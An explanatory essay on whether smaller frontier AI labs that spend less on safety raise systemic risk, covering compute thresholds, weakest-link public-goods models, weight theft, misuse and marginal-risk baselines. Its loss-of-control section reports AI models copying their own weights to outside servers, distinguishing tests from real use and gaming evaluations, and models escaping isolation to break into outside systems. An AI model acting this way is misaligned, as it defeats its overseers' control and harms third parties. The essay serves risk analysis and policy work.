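# Whether a smaller frontier AI lab that invests less in safety raises systemic risk

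## What counts as a smaller frontier lab, safety investment and systemic risk?

A frontier AI lab is a company or research group that trains general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The few that exist differ widely in revenue, staff, number of users and effort on safety. Some smaller labs train models nearly as capable as the leaders' but, according to critics, do less to prevent harm. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about how much such a lab adds to the danger from AI. Some argue that the danger of a model doesn't depend on who makes it. Others reply that a lab trailing the leaders adds little, since anyone who wanted to do harm could already use a better model. The disagreement matters in practice because some laws impose fewer requirements on developers below a certain size.

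### Frontier models and training compute

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon or evading human control through deception. The paper uses "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions it proposes come before anyone knows what a model can do. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such regulation would cover. "Frontier model" now commonly means one of the most capable models of its time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without becoming any less dangerous.

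Legislators often identify frontier models by training compute, the amount of computation used to make them, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, such as additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred million billion billion operations, would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month if each chip completed 400 trillion operations a second.

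Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in the dataset of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Extrapolating the trend, the group expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, and probably more of the smaller developers.

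Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a less reliable one as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require a tenth as much in a little over two years at the low end of that range, and in less than seven months at the high end.

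Developers also get more out of a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training (further refinement of the trained model) and from extra computing power at the time of use. None of the legal thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) counts computing power at the time of use. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to the company's concentration on post-training. xAI's Grok 4, by contrast, was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

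A lab with little money can also follow closely behind a much richer one. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of that went into the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a competitor who learns what worked can skip many of them. Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

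*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who considers hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* is less critical and keeps the thresholds as a first screen for models that need a closer look, roughly as Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

### Five measures of size

"Smaller" has no settled meaning. A lab can be small in revenue, staff, users, computing power or its owner's wealth, and these measures often rank labs differently.

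They differ most clearly for the maker of the Grok models. Musk founded it as xAI, and it is now a division of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Its models compete near the top. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on benchmarks of legal work and chip design but fell behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

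SpaceX's AI division is no longer small by revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives $7.56 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's figure. But customers pay a good deal less than that for Grok itself, because the total includes advertising and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, two of SpaceX's rivals. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic alone would account for about half of the third-quarter total. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in the second quarter. Advertising brought in $538 million in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

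The division looks even smaller when measured by users. Tunguz's investor blog, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, says 117 million people use Grok's features each month. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists SpaceX's AI division with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind as one of the five largest frontier developers by computing power. Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses, regardless of who owns it, so the capacity SpaceX rents to a competitor is not included in its total. A lack of money does not limit what SpaceX can spend on safety. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, after a quarter in which capital spending on the AI division alone was $16.4 billion.

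Safe Superintelligence is nearly the reverse. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A lab that follows this plan has no sales, however much its investors are prepared to spend, and no released model from which outsiders could judge how close it is to the frontier.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and the French company Mistral both release models and have far less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in its September 2025 funding round, while Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. But revenue is a poor guide to how widely people use DeepSeek's and Mistral's models, because both companies have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone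 can download. Developers earn nothing from much of the use of these models. They also cannot enforce safeguards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model or remove its filters.

Each measure of a lab's size is relevant to a different part of the risk. The number of users affects how often ordinary failures do harm. Capability, which computing power roughly indicates, determines how much harm the worst misuse could do, and a single determined user may be enough to cause it. The owner's wealth determines what precautions the lab could afford.

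### Safety investment as input and output

Safety investment is the people, computing power, money and time that a developer devotes to making its models less likely to do harm. Some of it goes to testing, in which staff and outside experts look for inputs that make a model misbehave and check whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Some goes to safeguards, which reduce the harm a model can do. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse (deliberate use of the model to cause harm) and protect its weights from theft. Some goes to alignment research, which tries to make models act as their developers intend. This research mainly aims to prevent loss of control, meaning harm from AI systems that act against those intentions in ways people cannot readily stop.

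Time is the easiest of these to overlook. A lab that delays a finished model for two months of testing loses two months of sales, but that loss doesn't appear in its safety budget.

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework is a promise to invest in safety, and most such promises were voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

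All of this describes what a lab puts into safety, which may not match how safe its models are. A lab can spend heavily on research that fails, or copy at little cost a method that took a competitor years to develop. Deutscher reported that when SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, the company claimed record scores on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. These are the seller's own claims about results, and they cover only one kind of safeguard. A model could pass both tests perfectly while its weights were stored on a badly protected server. It is also impossible to work out from the scores what SpaceX spent to achieve them.

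Risk depends on the output of safety investment, which is hard to observe. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. Outsiders often rely instead on inputs such as the number of safety staff.

"Invests less" can mean spending a smaller sum or a smaller share of the budget. If a large lab spends 5% of a $10 billion budget on safety and a small one spends 20% of $1 billion, the small lab spends four times the share but only $200 million, against the large lab's $500 million. For testing, the sum probably matters more, because finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs about the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Much of the cost of monitoring, however, rises with use.

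### Systemic risk, total risk and marginal risk

Risk, in the EU's AI Act as in the *International AI Safety Report*, is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Systemic risk has no such agreed meaning. In the broad sense, which is the one at stake in the debate over smaller labs, it is the risk of severe harm to society from all frontier AI development taken together. (Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for something else again, the effects of widespread AI use on such things as labour markets and human autonomy.)

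EU law ties systemic risk to particular AI models. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

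A strict reading of the capability test would exclude a model slightly behind the best. Article 51 narrows this gap by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. That threshold is a fiftieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

A lab's size is partly relevant by definition, because Article 3(65) refers to a model's "reach". According to Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach". Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and also counts registered end users. All else being equal, then, a lab with few customers poses less systemic risk in the EU's sense.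 But Article 3(65) joins reach and foreseeable harm with "or", so a model with a handful of users can still qualify through the harm it could foreseeably do. Reach is also a property of the model, not the company, so a small company's open-weight release may reach more people than a large company's paid product, though people who download it may not be counted as registered users.

Total risk is the overall probability and severity of harm from all developers combined. Marginal risk is how much one developer or model changes that total. If *R(S)* is the total risk from a set *S* of developers, the marginal risk of adding lab *x* is *R(S + x) − R(S)*. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which is the situation an assessor assumes would exist without the lab. A model that gives competent help with a cyberattack adds a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI, but it may add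 almost nothing if the attacker can already get better help from a competitor's model. Bengio and colleagues use the second kind of baseline, defining marginal risk as the increase beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An assessor could also assume that the lab had never existed and that its staff, chips and customers had gone to other developers. The marginal risk could then be negative if those developers were more reckless.

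Whether a smaller lab that invests less in safety raises systemic risk involves three questions. The first is how much risk its own models add, through misuse or loss of control, beyond what other models already make possible. The second is how its conduct affects other developers, who may shorten their own testing to keep up. Some safety frameworks provide for this in a competitor clause, under which a developer may relax its precautions if a rival omits them. The third is what rules should follow, especially for developers that the law might otherwise exempt because they are small.

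## How could a smaller lab add as much risk as a larger one?

Whether a small lab can endanger everyone depends on how separate labs' safety efforts combine. If only the total mattered, a small lab that neglected safety would add little risk. But when each landowner maintains one stretch of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest point, even if that stretch belongs to the smallest farm. People who worry about smaller labs think the most serious AI risks are more like the sea wall.

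### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good (a benefit that reaches people whether or not they contributed to it) was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contribution, as when many people pursue one vital prize and only one needs to succeed.

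*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to AI safety. Joint standards for assessing models follow the sum rule because they need contributions from many developers and governments. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) follows the best-shot rule, because every lab could use the method once one team had found it. Unsafe development follows the weakest-link rule because it could endanger everyone wherever it takes place, much as a disease that emerges in one country can spread to others.

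Some harms add up across labs, such as the number of people who get bad medical advice from chatbots. The danger that someone steals a powerful model and uses it to attack a power grid is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the thief needs only one lab with poor security. If a small lab trains a dangerous model and guards it badly, other labs' precautions can't make up for that. If the lab also does no alignment research, that barely affects the chance of an alignment breakthrough, which a better-funded team will probably make anyway.

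The rule also changes how much effort each participant is willing to put in. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian gives each participant a benefit if the system works and a cost for each unit of effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that lab A would put in 8 units of effort if the outcome depended on it alone, and lab B only 3, because B values safety less or finds it more expensive. If the sum of their efforts counts, A puts in 8 and B puts in nothing, since A provides more safety than B would have provided alone. The same happens if only the highest effort counts. If only the lowest effort counts, A has no reason to go beyond 3, because anything above B's level is wasted. In that case, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is.

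One advantage of weakest-link problems is that nobody can leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good least when its level depends on the smallest contribution (weakest link), more when it depends on the sum, and most when it depends on the largest (best shot). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where participants contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

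In Varian's model, a weakest-link system with identical participants is just as reliable with a hundred of them as with two. If their costs vary, reliability tends to fall as the group grows, because each newcomer may be someone for whom care is unusually expensive. The number of labs therefore matters less than the chance that one of them is much less careful than the rest.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) writes that as more developers learn to build advanced AI systems, some will probably be overconfident that their systems are safe, more tolerant of risk, or more interested in profit than in the harm to others. A developer that puts less into alignment may also have more left for capabilities, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems. However, Carlsmith points out that more responsible developers often have more money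 and talent.

### Loss of control before a model has customers

A lab can lose control of a model that it has never sold to anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for loss of control, none of which requires a large number of users. The model must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must put it in an environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what resources the model can reach and what it has permission to do.

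All three conditions could arise inside the lab. Developers cannot fully control what goals a model acquires in training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A much more capable model with a similarly mistaken goal might do well in testing, and the lab might then use it for in-house research.

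Inside the lab, the model would probably have fewer restrictions than a commercial product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that companies often make internal use of "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. If such a model evaded monitoring and copied itself to computers outside the lab, its developers might have no practical way to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and the model, given the chance, copied them to new servers.

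Outsiders would have little warning. A product on sale draws user complaints, press coverage and independent tests, but Kwon and Casper found that internal use produces no such signals. A lab with few or no customers is therefore harder to watch than a lab with millions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also treated internal use as a route to loss of control, and found that governance of it appeared to be absent.

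OpenAI had a serious failure of this kind in July 2026. According to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had instructed them to attack. OpenAI published this account in a policy proposal calling for stronger security standards across the industry, so it has a stake in the lessons readers draw, but it was also admitting its own failure. The incident is good evidence that models can do damage outside a lab before release, but because OpenAI is one of the largest labs, it is not evidence that smaller labs are more prone to such failures.

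OpenAI now treats training itself as a source of risk. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has separate precautions for research, internal use and external use. The company plans to contain models during research and to test and monitor them closely during internal use. For external use, it discusses protection "at scale".

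A lab's size still has some effect on this channel, because a lab with more computing power can run more experiments and more copies of a model, and each may be another opportunity for something to go wrong. But users and revenue are poor measures of this risk. For example, the modest number of people who use Grok is little guide to SpaceX's risk of losing control of a model in-house.

Experts also disagree about whether loss of control is plausible. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If they are right, loss of control adds little risk at a lab of any size.

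### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model. The harm the thief can then do depends on what the model is capable of, however few customers the lab had. If several labs have models of similar capability, a sensible thief would go to the one with the worst security, which is why this channel resembles the sea wall. (A lab that publishes its weights has nothing left to steal.)

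Good security takes money and time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that surveyed 272 experts, calls security a collective-action problem, because a developer that secures its model's weights puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while society gets the benefit. One model may help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so preventing its theft reduces all of these risks.

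Varian's model of attack and defence helps explain why a lab with low revenue might protect its weights too little. The chance of a breach depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up. If it costs the defender more, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. Varian was writing about computer systems in general, but the model also applies to weights. A lab with few sales may lose little commercially from a theft, while a hostile government could gain as much from stealing its weights as from stealing a market leader's. The lab has no commercial reason to consider the harm that government might then do to others.

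Google DeepMind has made the weakest-link argument in its own safety framework, writing that its security recommendations work only "if the entire frontier AI field applies them" (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). The claim is convenient for a company that would prefer not to pay for security its competitors lack, but it is plausible for equally capable models.

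The weakest-link argument applies to labs with weak security, which need not be small. Thieves may target a market leader if it has the best model, since that can be worth a harder break-in. A leader also tends to have more employees with access and more data centres holding copies, which gives an attacker more places to try. A small lab with twenty trusted researchers and one well-guarded cluster could be more secure than a company of thousands.

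### Misuse by people who look for weak safeguards

Most people choose a chatbot because it is good, cheap or familiar. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon also needs one that won't refuse. If such people try several models, the least protected one will attract a larger share of dangerous users than of users overall.

To illustrate this effect with invented figures, suppose that 20 people a year seriously seek a model's help with such a weapon, and that a lab with weak safeguards has 2% of all users. If the 20 choose a model the way other users do, the lab would get an average of 0.4 of them a year. If half of them instead search for the most permissive model, and it is this lab's, the lab would get about ten a year, roughly 25 times as many, even though its share of ordinary users is the same.

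Some safety frameworks have competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards to match a competitor's. Doing so leaves the level of misuse unchanged only if malicious people already know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, assessed these clauses and considered both assumptions questionable. A terrorist might never learn which model is easiest to misuse, or might find an open-weight model too difficult to run, and use a famous product instead. To the extent that this happens, misuse follows market share and a small lab adds less risk.

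Their other condition, which they thought unlikely to hold, is that a malicious person gains nothing from using two models together. For example, someone might get the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project from the best model and the openly harmful parts from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. In that case, a lab with poor safeguards can add risk even if its model is not the most capable. This does not show how much risk the lab adds when attackers already have an equivalent model.

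### The chance of at least one disaster

A short calculation combines the channels. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that lab *i* causes a disaster in a given year, by any route. Lab 1 gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p₁*, lab 2 with probability 1 − *p₂*, and so on. If the labs' failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them get through safely is the product of these numbers. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

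*P* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*)

Nobody has reliable values for these probabilities because, as Williams and colleagues point out, catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances to provide much data. The figures below are therefore invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Suppose four labs each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year. The chance that all four avoid one is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so the total risk is 3.9%. A fifth lab that is just as careful raises it to 4.9%. If the fifth lab has a 5% chance instead, it raises the total to 8.7%. That adds 4.8 percentage points, which is more than the other four labs combined.

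If the existing labs have a total risk of *R*, a new lab with probability *p* of causing a disaster adds *p*(1 − *R*), which is close to *p* when *R* is small. The formula does not include revenue, staff or users, so a small lab can add as much risk as a large one with the same *p*. Even a careful new lab adds some risk, because it is one more place where a disaster could start. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to loss of control, where a second model with a 1% chance of escaping could double the probability.

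Small annual risks also accumulate, as Carlsmith emphasises. If nothing changed for ten years, four labs that each had a 1% annual risk would have a 33% chance of at least one disaster. Adding the fifth lab, at 5% a year, would raise that chance to about 60%.

Under this formula, extra precautions at a careful lab still reduce the total risk when another lab is careless, whereas under a pure weakest-link rule they would achieve nothing. Cutting the fifth lab's risk from 5% to 4.5% lowers the total by 0.48 percentage points, and cutting one careful lab's risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers it by 0.46 points. The case for concentrating on the careless lab is that it has more risk to remove and may not yet have taken the easiest precautions.

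All of this assumes that the fifth lab's 5% doesn't depend on its size, which critics of smaller labs have to show. Suppose instead that the danger comes from running AI systems, that each of a lab's systems carries the same small risk, and that the fifth lab runs a tenth as many as it would at full size. Its 5% then falls to about 0.5%, and the total for all five labs is 4.4%. The fifth lab is still five times as dangerous per system as the others, but it adds only half as much risk as a careful full-size lab. It would have to be ten times as dangerous per system to add the same amount.

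Most real labs probably fall between these two cases. Some of their risk comes from having a dangerous model, and some from how much they and their customers use it. If 3 of the fifth lab's 5 percentage points came from having the model and 2 from use, a lab one-tenth the size would have a risk of 3.2%, and the total would be 7.0%. The argument about smaller labs therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from having the model.

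Of the three channels, theft carries the most risk that doesn't depend on a lab's size, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Misuse by determined people may also carry a lot of this risk, if they do search for the least protected model. Loss of control is harder to classify. A single training run could go disastrously wrong at a lab of any size, but loss of control has more chances to occur at a lab that runs a million copies of a model than at one that runs a thousand.

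### Harms that grow with use

Many everyday harms have almost no fixed part. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and worsening mental illness, all of which are likely to increase with the number of people exposed. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million does very little damage if it has only a few thousand conversations a year.

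Emotional dependence illustrates how the number of users affects the scale of harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a service with a billion weekly users would have 1.5 million such people. A service with a million weekly users and ten times the rate would have 15,000, or 1% as many. That would still be serious for those people and their families, and a good reason to criticise the company.

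If one terrorist releases a pathogen made with a model's help, the number of people harmed doesn't depend on how many customers the lab had. The same is true if a model copies itself out of a laboratory, or if someone attacks a power grid using stolen model weights. In these cases, the number of users matters only if it changes the chance that the event happens.

The division doesn't match the channels exactly, since misuse includes both kinds of harm. The damage from AI-written scam messages grows roughly in proportion to the number of fraudsters and how much they write, whereas one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill very large numbers of people.

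Severe harm can also build up from many smaller events. Carlsmith considers the possibility that many uncoordinated AI systems could each cause limited damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues think that structural risks, which arise as AI changes institutions and incentives, might grow with the number of systems in use. If the worst outcomes happen this way, a lab adds risk roughly in proportion to how much its systems are used, so lawmakers have less reason to worry about a lab with few users. The claim that a small lab can be as dangerous as a large one is therefore strongest for people who expect sudden disasters with a single origin.

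### When labs fail for the same reason

Labs are unlikely to fail independently. They use similar training methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other's models, so a flaw at one may exist at the others as well. Carlsmith's example of a shared factor is the difficulty of alignment. If alignment is easy, even careless labs may be safe, and if it is very hard, careful ones may fail too.

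Suppose the labs in this invented example share a source of risk. Each year, there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw in a training method they all use becomes dangerous. If it does, each careful lab has a 10% chance of disaster and the careless lab has a 50% chance. If it does not, all of them are safe. Each careful lab's overall risk is still 1% and the careless lab's is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disaster among the five labs falls to 6.7%, because some disasters that would have happened in different years now happen together.

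In the extreme case, the labs differ only in how severe the shared problem must be before they fail, so a careful lab fails only if the careless one does too. The total risk then equals the highest individual risk, as under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

| Labs (invented annual risks) | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
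| Four at 1%, fifth at 1% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Four at 1%, fifth at 5% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Four at 1%, fifth at 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

When the cause is fully shared, a fifth lab that is as careful as the others adds nothing to the chance of a disaster, but a careless one still adds 4 percentage points. A shared cause therefore weakens the objection to adding a lab much more than the objection to adding a careless one.

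A lower chance of at least one disaster doesn't necessarily mean less harm. With the fifth lab at 5%, the expected number of disasters is 0.09 a year in all three columns. A shared cause concentrates the disasters in fewer, worse years, and governments might find five simultaneous failures much harder to handle than five separate ones.

One lab's failure can also change the risk at the others. A frightening accident might persuade them to take more care before they made the same mistake. But Williams and colleagues warn that if several dangerous models escaped, they might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, and become harder to control together than any would be alone. The total risk would then be greater than if the failures were independent, and a small lab's model could do much of its harm by making another lab's escaped model more dangerous.

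## How much risk does a lab add when similar models already exist?

The main argument in defence of smaller labs is that even a careless one may add little risk if other labs have already released similar models, because its models would mostly give attackers what they already have.

### The case for marginal risk

The argument grew out of a dispute about open-weight models. By early 2024, many researchers had warned that people would use these models for phishing, disinformation or biological weapons. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that most of these warnings did not show how much the models added to existing dangers. For example, a language model might give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but so might a web search. In an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*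 (2024) summarises, some of the same researchers had recommended comparing open models with closed models or older technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step assessment. The assessor names a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes how much risk exists without open models and which defences already limit it. The assessor next examines what risk open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make their conclusions wrong.

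The method does not always favour the developer. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce than Photoshop had, and many of the models could run on a phone. (Some of the authors worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that release open models or host open software.)

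The same reasoning applies to a small lab's closed model. If the model gives attackers nothing new, forcing the lab to delay it hurts the lab and its customers without preventing any attacks. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because an assessor can give two models the same hacking test without knowing how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is. Williams and colleagues criticise the way some companies use marginal risk but still consider it a sensible approach in general.

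### The choice of baseline

Assessors can choose from several baselines. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that attackers have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. Williams and colleagues list other baselines, including human performance at the same task and the company's own previous model.

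*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an assessor might use a baseline without language models. For each step of an attack, the assessor uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice to estimate what would happen if the attacker had no language model. The assessor then repeats the estimate for an attacker who has one and compares the two.

The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model scores 72 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much it helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

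| Baseline | What attackers could already get | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 52 |
| Models available in 2023 | 30 | 42 |
| The lab's own previous model | 60 | 12 |
| The most helpful model available today | 70 | 2 |

All of these answers are correct. A government deciding how much to spend on cyber defence should look at the figure of 52, because it needs to know how far AI as a whole has helped attackers. If it is deciding whether to stop this particular lab, it should look at the figure of 2, because attackers would still have the other models. It therefore makes sense to compare a smaller lab with its competitors when asking what it adds, but a low figure on that comparison doesn't mean that the overall danger is acceptable.

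### The model an attacker would choose

For deliberate misuse, a simple formula captures the argument. Let *aᵢ* be the dangerous capability that an attacker can extract from model *i*, after allowing for its safeguards. If attackers know about every model and can use any of them, they will choose the one with the highest *a*. A newcomer then adds

max(0, *a*ₙₑᵥᵥ − the highest existing *aᵢ*)

Suppose the leading labs' models would be worth 100 to an attacker without safeguards, but strong safeguards reduce that to 60. The best open-weight model is less capable, but nobody can enforce safeguards on it, so it is worth 70 to an attacker. A smaller lab then releases a closed model that would be worth 95 without safeguards, and its weak safeguards reduce that only to 90. The attacker's best option rises from 70 to 90, so the lab has added 20 points of dangerous capability even though its model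 is less capable than the leaders'.

If the newcomer's model is worth only 70 to an attacker, it adds no risk, however careless the lab is. A much better model could also add no risk if the lab is careful. If the newcomer's safeguards cut the attacker's benefit by 40%, as the leaders' do, its model would be worth 57 to an attacker instead of 90. Under this formula, a lab adds risk when its model is more capable than the best open-weight model and its safeguards are too weak to cancel out the difference.

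The value of *a* also depends on the attacker. A professional hacker may get past safeguards that stop a beginner, and a government that steals the weights gets the full 95. For open-weight models, the relevant figure is what a skilled team could get after retraining the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing for this worst case instead of testing the model only as released.

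The same gain in capability can add different amounts of risk, depending on which attacks it makes possible. If the best available model's capability score rises from 70 to 90, an attack on a water system that requires a score of 80 becomes possible. If the attack requires 65, attackers could already do it, and if it requires 95, they still can't. When the attack requires 80, an increase from 79 to 81 could therefore matter more than one from 40 to 70.

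### How long the difference lasts

The newcomer's 20 points won't last if open-weight models keep improving. Once one of them also gives attackers 90, the newcomer's model no longer adds anything, so it only brings the danger forward by however long the open-weight models take to catch up.

The most recent overall estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a general performance index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and on this measure it grows by a day each day until someone releases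 a better open-weight model.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in overall capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for overall capability in the first part of 2026.

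The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar range for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which preceded GLM-5.3 and came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

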